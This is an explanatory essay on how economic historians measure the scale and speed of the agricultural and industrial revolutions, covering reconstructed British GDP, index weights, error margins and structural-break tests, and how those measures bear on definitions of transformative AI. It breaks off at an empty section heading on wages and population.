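# How large and how sudden were the agricultural and industrial revolutions? The measures of economic history and their use in AI forecasts

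## What has to be measured to call a change as large as the industrial revolution

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Holden Karnofsky (2016), co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. In the agricultural revolution, people took up farming. In the industrial revolution, Britain and then other countries took up machine production and began a rise in income that has continued since. The term was still in use in 2025, when Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* announced that its whole AI programme would be named "Navigating Transformative AI".

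*Transformative AI*, the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, contrasts the term with "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Those two terms describe what a system can do, while "transformative" describes its effect on the world. Determining whether transformative AI has arrived therefore requires measuring a change in the world and comparing it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

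Karnofsky conceded that his wording left a great deal to judgment, and he added a longer definition with three alternative conditions. AI would qualify if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology then became the main driver of a transition on the same scale. It would also qualify if AI-based surveillance, weapons or similar technologies themselves became the main driver of such a transition. Both conditions still depend on the original comparison. The remaining condition is numerical. AI would meet it by being able to do, unaided and at similar cost, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Because this condition tests ability, AI could in principle meet it before output or living standards had changed at all. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years,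 by 2036, at 10% or more, but there is no agreed way to judge whether it has arrived by then.

Three years later his colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually refers to a far smaller change. To show the scale intended, he charted six measures of human well-being and power, which changed far more after the industrial revolution than at any other time in recorded history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI from different authors and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They wrote that even definitions that named the industrial revolution left it unclear what a comparable change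 would be.

### The two revolutions in outline

The agricultural revolution, or Neolithic transition, is the shift from hunting and gathering to growing crops and keeping animals. *Let's go fishing*, a quantitative study of how small-scale societies feed themselves, counts at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. It dates the oldest cereals with physical marks of domestication to about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago. Other regions came later. In northern China, two kinds of millet were adapting to life in human settlements by 6,500 years ago, according to Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) in *Unravelling domestication*. Gillis and colleagues also warn against dividing foragers sharply from farmers, since many societies tended wild plants or mixed the two ways of getting food.

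Perhaps 6 million people were alive when the transition to farming began, according to BioNumbers' *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present*. Farming then raised the birth rate. In *When the world's population took off*, Bocquet-Appel (2011) used the share of young skeletons in ancient cemeteries to estimate an increase of two births per woman.

The industrial revolution is far better documented than the agricultural revolution but no easier to define. In his *Editor's Introduction* to a volume of essays on the subject, the economic historian Joel Mokyr gives the usual dates as 1760 to 1830. In 1769, James Watt patented the separate condenser, which made steam engines practical for many more uses, and Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a cotton-spinning machine. Cotton, iron and engineering changed first, and most of the economy changed much later.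 *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) reports that the world's income per person has risen about tenfold over the past two centuries.

Historians of Britain also use "agricultural revolution" for the new crop rotations, enclosure of common land and better livestock breeding of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries. That was a much smaller event than the Neolithic transition, and its size is disputed. Mokyr cites one estimate that farm output grew by 0.75% a year in the closing decades of the eighteenth century, and another that it hardly grew over the whole century. From here on, "agricultural revolution" means the Neolithic transition.

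### Which quantity, which place, which period

Mokyr denies that any test could settle whether the industrial revolution was abrupt. National income and total consumption grew gradually in those years, while patents and cotton output grew much faster, and he asks which of these "measures" the event. Growth rates differed widely even within industry. In figures he quotes, the annual growth of cotton output rose from 1.37% in 1700–1760 to 7.57% in 1760–1800, and that of iron from 0.60% to 4.10%, but linen's rose only from 1.25% to 1.44%.

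Historians choose different series because they disagree about what the industrial revolution was. Mokyr sorts them into four schools: those who see mainly a change in markets and social relations, those who see the rise of the factory, those who look at the growth of the whole economy, and those who put technology first. The technology school believes most firmly in a sudden break, and it can cite patenting, which began to rise much faster in the late 1750s. Economists who work with national totals have found little evidence of one.

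A comparison with the industrial revolution could also refer to either Britain or the world. Clark, in *Industrial Revolution*, notes that the term covers both the transformation of the British economy between 1760 and 1850 and the world economy's general shift, around 1800, from very slow to rapid and lasting efficiency gains. He considers the worldwide meaning more important, and calls the word "industrial" a misnomer for it because farming has since gained efficiency as fast as the rest of the economy.

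The date given for a revolution can mark either its cause or its effect. Muehlhauser suggests in a footnote that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. Similarly, AI could set off an equally large transition decades before any statistic showed it. If the date marks the cause, a forecast of "transformative AI by 2036" might be correct even if there were no measurable effect by 2036.

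### Four things a measure can capture

Once the quantity, place and period are settled, there are still four different things to measure about the change. The first is the level finally reached, expressed as how many times larger output, population or income became. The second is the growth rate, the percentage by which the quantity rises each year. The third is the change in the growth rate, or acceleration, which Mokyr considers the key concept because Britain was already growing before 1760. The fourth is the time it took to move from the old rate or level to the new one. "Large" may refer to any of the first three, while "sudden" refers to the fourth.

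Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate when that rate is small. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to output per person in England and, from 1700, Britain. They found that it grew by 0.03% a year before 1663, a rate at which it would double in about 2,300 years. Growth rose to 0.27% a year from 1707 to 1822, which would double output per person in about 260 years, and to 1.03% after 1822, which would double it in about 68.

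The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the baseline. Growth after 1822 was about 34 times as fast as before 1663 and nearly four times as fast as in 1707–1822. But Crafts and Mills also found a spurt of 0.84% a year between 1663 and 1707, and the rate after 1822 was less than a quarter higher than that.

The size of a change in economic growth doesn't determine how suddenly it happens. In a hypothetical economy, output stands at 100 and has long grown by 0.1% a year. In one future, the growth rate rises by 0.01 percentage points every year for two centuries, until it reaches 2.1%. In the other, it jumps overnight from 0.1% to 0.3% and stays there.

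| Years from the start | Output with no change | Output with the slow creep | Output with the overnight jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 104 | 113 | 113 |
| 100 | 111 | 183 | 135 |
| 200 | 122 | 898 | 182 |

The creeping change is a ninefold rise, but no year in it looks different from the year before. The jump triples the growth rate at once, and a statistician with good data could date it exactly, but output has still not doubled after two centuries. For almost forty years the economy with the jump is the richer of the two, so an observer who judged by output alone in year 30 would mistake the jump for the great transformation.

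A sudden change in one part of an economy can also look slow in figures for the whole. Mokyr gives the example of a modern sector that produces 10% of output and grows at 4% a year, beside a traditional sector that grows at 1%. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of output, so it starts at 1.3%. If neither sector's growth rate changes, total growth is still only 1.39% after ten years, and it reaches 2.5% after 74 years, when the sectors are equal in size. Mokyr argues that this pattern fits the British record fairly well, and that it is therefore unsurprising that the effects on the whole economy took until 1830 or 1840 to show.

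Claims about AI often don't separate the size of a change from its speed. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gives both when he says AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster" (quoted in McDowell 2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports his explanation that this means a decade instead of a century. His claim is still hard to turn into a number, because "10 times the impact" can be read in more than one way. Suppose one industrial revolution doubles output per person in a century, which takes 0.7% growth a year. The same doubling in a decade takes about 7% a year. If "10 times the impact" means ten times the gain, output per person must rise elevenfold in the decade, or 27% a year. If it means ten industrial revolutions one after another, as in The Decoder's headline, output per person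 must double every year.

### Total output and output per person

Total output is output per person multiplied by population, so for small changes its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. Total output and output per person can move in opposite directions. The fourteenth-century Black Death killed nearly half of England's people, and Crafts and Mills find that output per person afterwards settled about 40% higher. These figures imply that total output fell by roughly 30%. Trend growth in output per person was 0.03% a year both before and after the plague, so the plague raised the level of output per person without changing its growth rate.

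For the agricultural revolution the choice matters even more, because in a Malthusian economy, one where population growth eats up gains in output, better technology need not make anyone richer in the long run. Ashraf and Galor set out the mechanism in a short model. Output per worker is

y = (AX / L)^α,

where A is the level of technology, X the amount of land, L the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1. With more workers on the same land, each produces less. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each surviving child costs ρ, so every adult (the model gives each child a single parent) raises γy/ρ children. Population holds steady when that number is exactly one, which happens when income per worker equals ρ/γ.

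Technology does not appear in ρ/γ. If A doubles, income rises at first and more children survive, so L grows and pushes income back down. The process stops once L has doubled as well. Total output has then doubled, and output per worker has returned to its original level.

Ashraf and Galor tested this on countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE, using the time since a region took up farming as a stand-in for its level of technology. An earlier start was associated with denser population but had no statistically significant effect on income per person. Income figures for such remote dates are rough and could hide a modest effect, but the estimated effects on income were also about a tenth the size of those on density. England after the plague fits the model less well, since income per person stayed high for generations, perhaps because the population did not recover until the early seventeenth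 century. On balance, the evidence supports the model's main point about farming. The Neolithic transition was huge when measured by population or total output, but it may have barely changed income per person.

The industrial revolution raised both total output and output per person, though by different amounts. In the smoothed trends of Crafts and Mills, growth in British total output peaked at well over 2% a year in the mid-nineteenth century, against about 1.25% for output per person. Population growth accounts for most of the gap.

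The change looks even smaller in world figures, for the same reason that Mokyr's modern sector hardly moved his total. If a country with 3% of world output raises its growth rate by a full percentage point, world growth rises by 0.03 of a point. World figures are also much less reliable. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to What We Owe the Future, identified only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth with methods near best practice, by Brad De Long and the Maddison Project. De Long's series goes back a million years, but it combines population estimates with figures for output per person that cover only the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. For Britain, Crafts and Mills had output estimates for every year since 1270.

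## Reconstructed national accounts: how British growth was revised downward

Governments in western Europe and North America began to publish national accounts only during or shortly after the Second World War. For earlier centuries, historians have to reconstruct them from farm records, customs ledgers, tax returns and probate inventories (lists of what people owned when they died). Since the first accounts for industrialising Britain appeared in 1962, historians have lowered their estimate of annual output growth between 1801 and 1830 from 2.7% to about 1.6%, and the case for a gradual industrial revolution rests largely on this revision.

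### Estimating output without official statistics

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Economists can calculate it by adding up what each industry produces, what people earn from producing it, or what buyers spend on it, and in theory the three totals are equal. Historians of the years before 1870 mostly use the first method, according to *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020). *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen, 2010) used it to produce the first annual GDP series for Great Britain in that period.

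Broadberry and van Leeuwen began with physical quantities. Around 1700, English farmers sowed about 2 million acres with wheat, and each acre yielded about 14.4 bushels net of seed, for a total of some 29 million bushels. England also had about 360,000 milk cattle. If 90% of them gave milk, at 272 gallons each, they produced some 88 million gallons a year. Broadberry and van Leeuwen subtracted the oats and pulses that working horses and oxen ate, since that fodder went into producing other crops.

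For industry they relied partly on excise records, which show how much paper, leather and soap were taxed. Where no record of output survived, they used a stand-in, such as imports of raw silk for silk cloth or the number of new book titles for printing. Estimates for the service sector depend most on stand-ins. Broadberry and van Leeuwen assumed that domestic service grew exactly as fast as population, which rules out any growth per person in that trade.

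Tons of iron can't be added to gallons of milk, so the next step is to value each quantity at the prices of a chosen year. A sector's share of the total value is its weight in the index. In 1700 the weights were 28.0% for farming, 37.8% for industry and 34.2% for services. Because these shares change over time, Broadberry and van Leeuwen switched to new weights in 1740, 1780 and 1820 and joined the four periods into one chained index.

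An index shows only how output changed from year to year. To convert it into pounds, historians need a benchmark year with enough evidence to measure the whole economy. Broadberry and van Leeuwen chose 1841, for which other researchers had compiled an input-output table, a record of what each industry bought from and sold to the others. They then used the index to calculate output in earlier and later years from the 1841 level.

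Other historians have estimated real output by dividing money incomes by a price index, a step called deflation. Their results depend heavily on the index. In Deane and Cole's figures, which Broadberry and van Leeuwen reproduce, British national income rose by 47%, from £232 million in 1801 to £340 million in 1831. Real output grew by 2.0% a year if prices fell by a fifth over those thirty years, and by 2.7% a year if they fell by a third.

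### How index weights change a growth rate

An invented economy shows how much the weights matter. Over 60 years its cotton output rises tenfold, and the output of everything else rises by half. If cotton has a weight of 5% in the first year, total output ends at

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.925

times its starting level, which is growth of 1.1% a year. If cotton has a weight of 25%, total output ends at 3.625 times its starting level, and growth is 2.2% a year. The physical record is identical in both cases.

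Weights also depend on which year's prices a historian uses, and the prices of fast-growing goods tend to fall. By the early nineteenth century, coarse cotton yarn cost about a third of its mid-eighteenth-century price, according to Harley (2013), in *British and European Industrialization*. If the price of cotton in the invented economy also falls to a third, relative to other prices, its 5% weight shrinks to 1.7% at the later prices, and growth drops from 1.1% to 0.8% a year. Neither set of prices is correct, and Broadberry and van Leeuwen compromised between them by changing the weights every few decades.

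For almost thirty years, the standard index of British industrial production overstated growth because of a mistake in its weights. Walther Hoffmann, who published it in 1955, had output series for industries that made up only 56% of industrial output. He scaled up their weights in proportion to reach 100%, which nearly doubled the weights of cotton and iron. In effect, he assumed that the unmeasured industries had grown as fast as the measured ones, including cotton. In the invented economy, the same scaling would raise cotton's weight from 10% to 18% and growth from 1.4% to 1.9% a year.

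### From Deane and Cole to the present series

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first national accounts for the period in 1962. They estimated eighteenth-century farm output by assuming that each person always ate the same amount of corn, with a small adjustment for foreign trade. For the early nineteenth century, they adjusted money incomes in benchmark years for price changes. In 1981 Charles Feinstein, relying on their work, estimated that output grew 1.1% a year in 1761–1800 and 2.7% in 1801–1830. This jump fitted easily with the economist Walt Rostow's idea of a "take-off", a short, dramatic surge of investment and growth.

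Knick Harley corrected Hoffmann's industrial index in 1982. He kept cotton and iron at their true weights and scaled up only the other industries to represent those missing from the index. He also replaced some of Hoffmann's older series. His correction removed much of the sudden acceleration that Hoffmann had found in the last decades of the eighteenth century.

Nicholas Crafts revised the rest of the economy in a 1985 book. He estimated how much food people would have bought as incomes and prices changed, rather than assuming that corn consumption was constant. For 1700–1760 he assumed that a 10% rise in income raised demand for farm products by 7%, and for later years he also assumed that a 10% rise in their relative price cut demand by 8%. Because farm output was a large part of national income, he had to repeat the calculation for the earlier period until his figures for the two were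 consistent. In services, he found that Deane and Cole's price index made commerce grow implausibly fast after 1800, so he assumed that commerce grew at the same rate as national income.

Crafts and Harley brought their results together in 1992, with a revised index of industrial output. They concluded that growth sped up during the industrial revolution, but slowly and from a higher starting level than Deane and Cole had supposed. Economic historians call this the Crafts-Harley view.

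Broadberry and van Leeuwen's annual series became part of a larger reconstruction, *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, which they published in 2015 with Bruce Campbell, Alexander Klein and Mark Overton. They added several industrial series, including new figures for bar iron, and replaced Crafts's estimates of food demand with counts of acres, yields and animals. The counts changed the timing of farm growth considerably. The Crafts-Harley estimate for 1760–1780 was raised from 0.13% a year to 0.74%, and the one for 1801–1830 was cut from 1.18% to 0.45%. Since farming made up between a fifth and a third of the economy, the cut accounts for nearly all of the downward revision to total growth after 1801, from 1.9% to 1.7% in the 2010 version.

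The table shows yearly growth in total output. The first and last rows come from Crafts (2019), *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, and the Crafts-Harley rates come from Clark (2000), *Too Much Revolution*. Start and end dates differ by a year between sources.

| Estimate | 1760–1800 | 1801–1830 | Main change from the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole (1962), as used by Feinstein (1981) | 1.1% | 2.7% | First national accounts for the period |
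| Harley (1982) | Industry only | Industry only | Lower weights for cotton and iron |
| Crafts (1985), restated in Crafts and Harley (1992) | 1.0% | 1.9% | New treatment of prices, farming and services |
| Broadberry and co-authors (2015) | 1.2% | 1.6% | Farm output counted from acres, yields and animals |

The revisions barely changed average growth before 1800 but cut growth after 1800 by two-fifths, which removed most of the acceleration between the two periods. Growth rises by 1.6 percentage points from the first period to the second in Feinstein's figures, by 0.9 of a point in the Crafts-Harley figures, and by less than half a point in the 2015 figures. Part of the remaining acceleration came before 1800, since output in the newest series grew by 0.85% a year in 1760–1780 and 1.48% in 1780–1800. Growth rose further, to 2.4%, after 1830.

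Population grew by about 1.4% a year between 1801 and 1830, which left little growth in output per person. Broadberry and van Leeuwen found growth of 0.25% a year per person when they compared the single years 1801 and 1830, and 0.42% when they compared ten-year averages. A boom or slump in the first or last year can therefore affect the estimate as much as some of the revisions. The choice matters less for the size of the break, because both figures are far below the 1.2% they found for 1830–1870. Crafts (2021) again concluded in a later survey, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, that the acceleration was gradual and that there had been no take-off.

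### A richer and more industrial Britain before 1760

Slower growth after 1760 implies that Britain was already richer in 1760 than previously estimated. Historians know more about the size of the economy in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so they work backwards from the later date. If output in 1830 is set at 100, output in 1760 comes to 29 with Feinstein's growth rates and 39, about a third more, with the 2015 estimates. Both calculations use the same population for 1760, so the 2015 estimates also make output per person about a third higher.

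To explain that higher starting level, historians have looked for growth before the industrial revolution. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, reports output per person in 1750 as $1,710 in 1990 international dollars, a unit for comparing countries and centuries. This is more than four times the $400 often taken as bare subsistence, and more than double the English figure of $777 for 1348. The gains came slowly. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per person grew 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. In the revised accounts, output therefore rose by a smaller multiple during the industrial revolution, and more of Britain's lead over poorer economies dates from before it.

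Evidence on occupations also supports the downward revision. The older figures that Clark tabulates put 48% of workers in farming in 1760. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen later estimated 36.8% for 1759, with 33.9% already in industry. By 1851 industry's share had risen to 45.6%, a substantial increase, but a smaller one than historians had believed. Much of the move out of farming had happened between 1522 and 1759, as spinning, weaving and metalworking spread without much new machinery.

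Campop (2025), the Cambridge Group for the History of Population and Social Structure, likewise writes that before 1750 industry could raise its share of output only by employing a larger share of men, and that mechanised factories made this unnecessary from the late eighteenth century.

The new occupational figures leave the growth of industrial output unchanged but attribute more of it to output per worker and less to the number of workers. Crafts and Harley estimated that industrial output grew by about 1.6% a year between 1760 and 1801. The labour force grew by about 0.8% a year. If only a quarter of workers had been in industry in 1759, and 36.4% (the share now accepted) in 1801, the number of industrial workers would have grown by about 1.7% a year and output per worker would not have grown at all. Broadberry and his colleagues found that the share in 1759 was already 33.9%, which implies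 that the number of industrial workers grew by only about 1.0% a year and output per worker by roughly 0.7%.

In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2014) recalculated the sector figures on this basis. He found that output per industrial worker grew faster than he and others had believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. He revised growth in farming productivity downward, and Broadberry notes that industry now shows faster productivity growth than farming, the reverse of what early estimates had seemed to show. Crafts judged that the Crafts-Harley view of the whole economy remained "basically intact". The industrial revolution looks as gradual in national output as it did before, but it now stands out more clearly in industrial output per worker.

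### What national totals leave out

In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990), the historians of industry Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson attacked the whole approach and argued that the change was far more radical than the national accounts showed. Some of their criticisms concern the data. Crafts had weighted the sectors using occupational tables whose own compiler, Peter Lindert, warned that the figures for large groups could be wrong by as much as 60%. Crafts's sample of industries left out food processing, metal wares, furniture, chemicals and engineering. His coal figures for 1750–1815 were 14% to 24% below another historian's.

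National accounts measure growth in the output of known goods, so they deal badly with goods introduced after the series began. A new good usually starts at a high price that soon falls, which makes its weight in the index hard to set. Berg and Hudson point to the metal trades, where makers replaced precious metals with cheap alloys and introduced new kinds of goods without powered machinery, changes that an output index can mostly miss.

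Regional growth also differed widely from the national totals. British output of woollen textiles rose by 150% over the eighteenth century, and Yorkshire's share of it rose from about 20% to about 60%. These figures imply that Yorkshire's output grew 7.5-fold, or 2% a year, while output in the rest of the country rose by only a quarter. Berg and Hudson argue that growth on this scale must have transformed the county's credit, trade and organisation, and in part its techniques.

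Their other main complaint was that historians had counted mostly men. Lindert took his occupations from burial records, which contain little about the work of women and children. Yet employers tried out new machines and new forms of discipline first on women and children, who were cheap to hire. The original spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, had a horizontal wheel that best suited the posture of children aged nine to twelve.

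Berg and Hudson also denied that the economy divided neatly into a modern and a traditional part. Cotton manufacturers who ran steam-powered spinning mills also employed handloom weavers who worked at home, and Yorkshire's artisan clothmakers pooled their money to build mills. They thought Crafts could not find the industrial revolution because he was mistakenly looking for a jump in national growth.

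Crafts and Harley replied in their 1992 restatement, which revised their industrial index but upheld the finding of slow growth. Berg and Hudson responded with a further comment, *Growth and change* (1994). In later work, Crafts and Harley both defended the finding by pointing to how small the new industries were. Crafts notes that textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of workers even in 1851, fewer than domestic service and distribution. Harley agrees that the famous inventions were "massive breakthroughs" and an early sign of faster technical change, but argues that they were too small a part of the economy to transform it by themselves.

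The reply is persuasive on total output. Industry made up about a third of the economy, and Broadberry and van Leeuwen estimate that it grew by 2.6% a year in 1801–1830. For industry alone to restore total growth to Feinstein's 2.7%, industrial output would have had to grow by about 5.5% a year, rising nearly fivefold over the three decades instead of doubling as they estimate. Missing trades and unrecorded new products could hardly account for so large a difference. However, Berg and Hudson believe that the accounts also undercount services, which would narrow the gap.

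The regional argument doesn't require the national totals to be wrong, because even a correct average hides places that changed quickly. Yorkshire's history is a better guide than national GDP to how sudden the industrial revolution was for the people living through it.

The argument about women's work has become somewhat more accepted since 1990. Crafts accepts that mid-eighteenth-century employment looks more industrial once historians count women properly. Leigh Shaw-Taylor, who leads the Cambridge research on occupations, gave About Manchester a rough estimate that between 60% and 80% of adult women worked in 1760, compared with 43% in 1851. If that is right, the workforce grew more slowly than the population, and output per worker grew faster than output per person. The estimate fits less well with Berg and Hudson's view that the role of women and children in manufacturing peaked during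 the industrial revolution, though that role could have peaked while women's work overall declined.

### Accounts built from incomes

Gregory Clark estimated English farm output from incomes and found even slower growth than Crafts and Harley. All the money from a farm's sales must go to wages, rent or a return to the owners of its equipment and animals, so Clark added up these three payments, using estate accounts and the records of charities that let out land. The total rose from £38.3 million around 1700 to £102.5 million in the 1860s. Farm prices nearly doubled over those years, so real output rose by only about 40%, whereas it almost quadrupled in the Crafts-Harley figures.

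A lower estimate of farm growth reduces estimated growth for the whole economy in two ways. Farming itself contributes less growth, and if farm output in 1860 is known, slower growth means that farm output was larger in 1760, which gives the slowest-growing sector more weight. Clark calculated that his correction would cut the rise in output per person between 1760 and 1860 from 65% to 31%.

Clark recognized a problem with his estimate that farm output rose by no more than half between 1700 and 1850. It implies that output per person fell from £14.1 to £6.7 in 1851 prices, yet incomes were rising, and family budgets from the period show that people with more money bought more food. He partly explained the fall by arguing that farms in 1700 had also supplied much of the country's fuel, building material and fibre. The physical evidence also counts against his estimate. Broadberry and van Leeuwen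 estimate that the English wheat harvest, net of seed, more than doubled between the 1700s and the 1850s, and that farm output grew by about 0.7% a year from 1700 to 1830, almost exactly the Crafts-Harley rate.

Clark later estimated GDP from wages, rents and returns on capital. The main dispute over these estimates is about working days. Most surviving wage records give pay per day, so a historian has to assume how many days people worked in a year, and Clark assumed that the number never changed. If a labourer earned 10 pence a day throughout his life but went from working 200 days a year to 250, his yearly income would rise by a quarter, but an estimate that held his working days fixed would show no growth.

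Broadberry argues that this is what happened to England as a whole between the Black Death and the industrial revolution, and that Clark's series is therefore "not a reliable guide to long-term growth". Broadberry is defending his own series, but Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf independently found a long rise in days worked by comparing daily wages with the yearly pay of workers on long contracts. The size of the rise is less certain, and Crafts warns that estimates of hours worked are "not very reliable". On present evidence, the output-based estimates are more convincing because they don't depend on how long people worked.

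### How large the errors may be

Feinstein thought that historians should publish a margin of error with every series. Without one, readers cannot tell a careful count from a guess. According to Broadberry, economists have tested theories in leading journals on Angus Maddison's widely used figures for world output as if they were firm data, though the figures for the years before 1870 contain many guesses. Feinstein graded each series by judgment. Grade A meant an error of less than 5% either way, B 5% to 15%, C 15% to 25%, and D, for conjectures, more than 25%.

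Historians who use the scheme usually treat the margin as a 95% confidence interval, though Broadberry calls the statistical basis for this "somewhat tenuous". An aggregate such as GDP can be given a better grade than its component series because overestimates in some partly offset underestimates in others, but only if the errors are independent.

An acceptable margin of error in the level of output can produce a large one in its growth rate. Suppose that the British figures for 1800 and 1830 are each accurate to within 10%, the middle of grade B, and that their errors are unrelated. The ratio between them is then accurate to within about 14%, or about half a percentage point of growth a year over thirty years. Estimated growth of 1.6% a year could therefore have been anywhere from 1.1% to 2.1%. That range includes the Crafts-Harley figure of 1.9% but not Feinstein's 2.7%. It also includes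 the 1.2% estimated for 1760–1800, so with these margins the figures alone could not establish that total output grew faster after 1800.

The true uncertainty may be smaller, since historians used much the same sources for both years and an error common to both levels cancels out of the ratio. But averaging over a longer period does not remove an error in the weights. Too large a weight for cotton, like Hoffmann's, raises estimated growth in every year that cotton grows faster than the rest of industry.

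## When growth sped up: break tests, wages and population

Estimates of output for single years, such as 1800 and 1830, are too uncertain to show whether growth sped up between them. But Broadberry and his colleagues estimated output for every year from 1270 to 1870, which gives statisticians enough observations to look for structural breaks, the dates when trend growth changed. Economists have also used wages and population, rather than output, to date the change.

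### Fitting a trend with breaks

On a graph of the logarithm of output, steady growth is a straight line, and its slope is the growth rate. A segmented trend consists of several straight lines joined end to end. Crafts and Mills fitted one to output per person from 1270 to 1913, using the equation

x_t = μ + βt + δ₁D₁,t + … + δ_mD_m,t + u_t.

Here x_t is the logarithm of output per person in year t, μ is a constant and β is the growth rate of the first segment. Each D is zero until its break date and then counts the years since, so the matching δ is the change in the growth rate at the break. u_t is the gap between actual output and the trend. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so Crafts and Mills let each year's gap depend on earlier ones.

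The growth rate in any period is β plus all the δs up to that point. For example, the initial 0.026% a year plus the 0.816 percentage points added in 1663 gives the 0.84% of the late seventeenth century. Besides the breaks at 1663, 1707 and 1822, Crafts and Mills put two at 1348 and 1352, which let output per person jump during the Black Death. They required growth to be the same before and after the plague, and a test narrowly failed to reject this restriction at the 5% level (p = 0.08).

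| Period | Yearly growth in output per person | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663, leaving out the plague years | 0.03% | 0.00% to 0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68% to 1.00% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21% to 0.33% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97% to 1.09% |

At these rates, output per person rose by about 45% in the 44 years after 1663, but by only 37% in the next 115 years, which include all but the last few years of the industrial revolution as Mokyr dates it.

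Total output sped up four decades before output per person did, because population was growing quickly. Trend growth in total output rose from 0.60% to 2.04% a year after 1781. Crafts and Mills found that a smooth curve fitted total output after 1781 better than a straight line did. On that curve, growth peaked at 2.27% a year in 1857, with an interval from 1.93% to 2.61%, and then declined. Growth in industrial output peaked earlier and higher, at 2.99% a year in 1842.

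The confidence intervals in the table are narrow partly because they leave out any uncertainty about the break dates. Crafts and Mills chose the dates by eye, starting from Broadberry and his colleagues' account of the period. They considered the available algorithms for finding breaks unsuitable, because these were not designed for trends whose segments join at the breaks and tend to assume that one year's deviation from the trend is unrelated to the next year's. Their objection is reasonable, but a break placed where the line visibly bends will look more significant than one fixed in advance.

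Crafts and Mills also used the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which needs no break dates. It draws a smooth curve through a series and lets trend growth change a little every year. On this curve, growth in output per person stayed close to zero until the late seventeenth century, then rose to a peak in the mid-nineteenth century. But yearly growth varied so much around the trend that the standard error was about 0.8 percentage points. No difference in trend growth between periods was statistically significant at conventional levels, and even after the industrial revolution, growth in output per person was not clearly above zero.

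Crafts and Mills preferred the segmented trend, and thought it would be wrong to conclude from this that Victorian growth might have been an accident. They are probably right about the nineteenth century, when output per person rose for decades. But the contrast shows that much of the precision in the table comes from assuming that growth was constant between a few known dates.

The dates of the breaks are disputed. In 2013 David Greasley, Jakob Madsen and Mark Wohar extended the same output series to 2011, allowed exactly two breaks and found them at 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills call this analysis superficial and note that it was a side issue in the paper, which did not report growth rates for the three segments. Even so, the later break is 31 years from the one Crafts and Mills found, and the earlier break is 81 years from their 1663.

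### Whether shocks became permanent

Greasley and Les Oxley had earlier proposed a different way to recognise an industrial revolution, based on how long a shock to output lasts. Suppose a bad year leaves output 10% below its trend. If four-fifths of the gap carries over from each year to the next, output is only about 1% below trend after ten years. Economists call such a series trend stationary. If the whole gap carries over, output never returns to its old trend, and the series has a unit root.

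In *Structural change and unit root testing*, Greasley and Oxley (1994) applied unit-root tests to British industrial production from 1700 to 1913 and found three distinct phases. They identified the middle phase, 1780 to 1851, as the industrial revolution, arguing that shocks had permanent effects in those years and temporary effects before and after. In *Technological Epochs and British Industrial Production, 1700-1992*, Greasley and Oxley (1996) reported that shocks were also more persistent during the industrial revolution than in the twentieth century. The idea is appealing because a useful invention should raise output permanently, while a bad harvest should lower it only temporarily.

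Crafts and Mills replied in 1994 that an industrial revolution is a large rise in trend growth, however the shocks behave. They also objected that Greasley and Oxley had assumed a straight trend in their unit-root test, which compares permanent shocks with temporary deviations from a trend. If growth was speeding up, output would keep moving away from any straight line, and the curve would look like a run of permanent shocks in the test. With a curved trend, Crafts and Mills rejected the unit root.

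Crafts and Mills repeated the exercise on the newer output figures. Using a straight trend, they could not reject a unit root in industrial output for 1782–1851, as Greasley and Oxley would expect, but they decisively rejected one for 1782–1913 using a curved trend. The choice of trend also affects the result for output per person. Shocks appeared permanent when they fitted a single straight trend to the whole period after 1663, but faded in every segment once they allowed for the breaks at 1707 and 1822.

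Greasley and Oxley's criterion has another problem. In the new series, industrial output from 1270 to 1446 also behaves as if shocks were permanent, and nobody thinks England had an industrial revolution then. The test may still describe something real about the years after 1780, but it can't identify an industrial revolution by itself.

Tests on separate industries fit better with the technology school's view of a widespread change. Pereira (2010) tested each industry for structural breaks to see whether faster growth was confined to cotton and iron. He concluded that output growth had accelerated in most industrial sectors.

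### Reading productivity from wages and population

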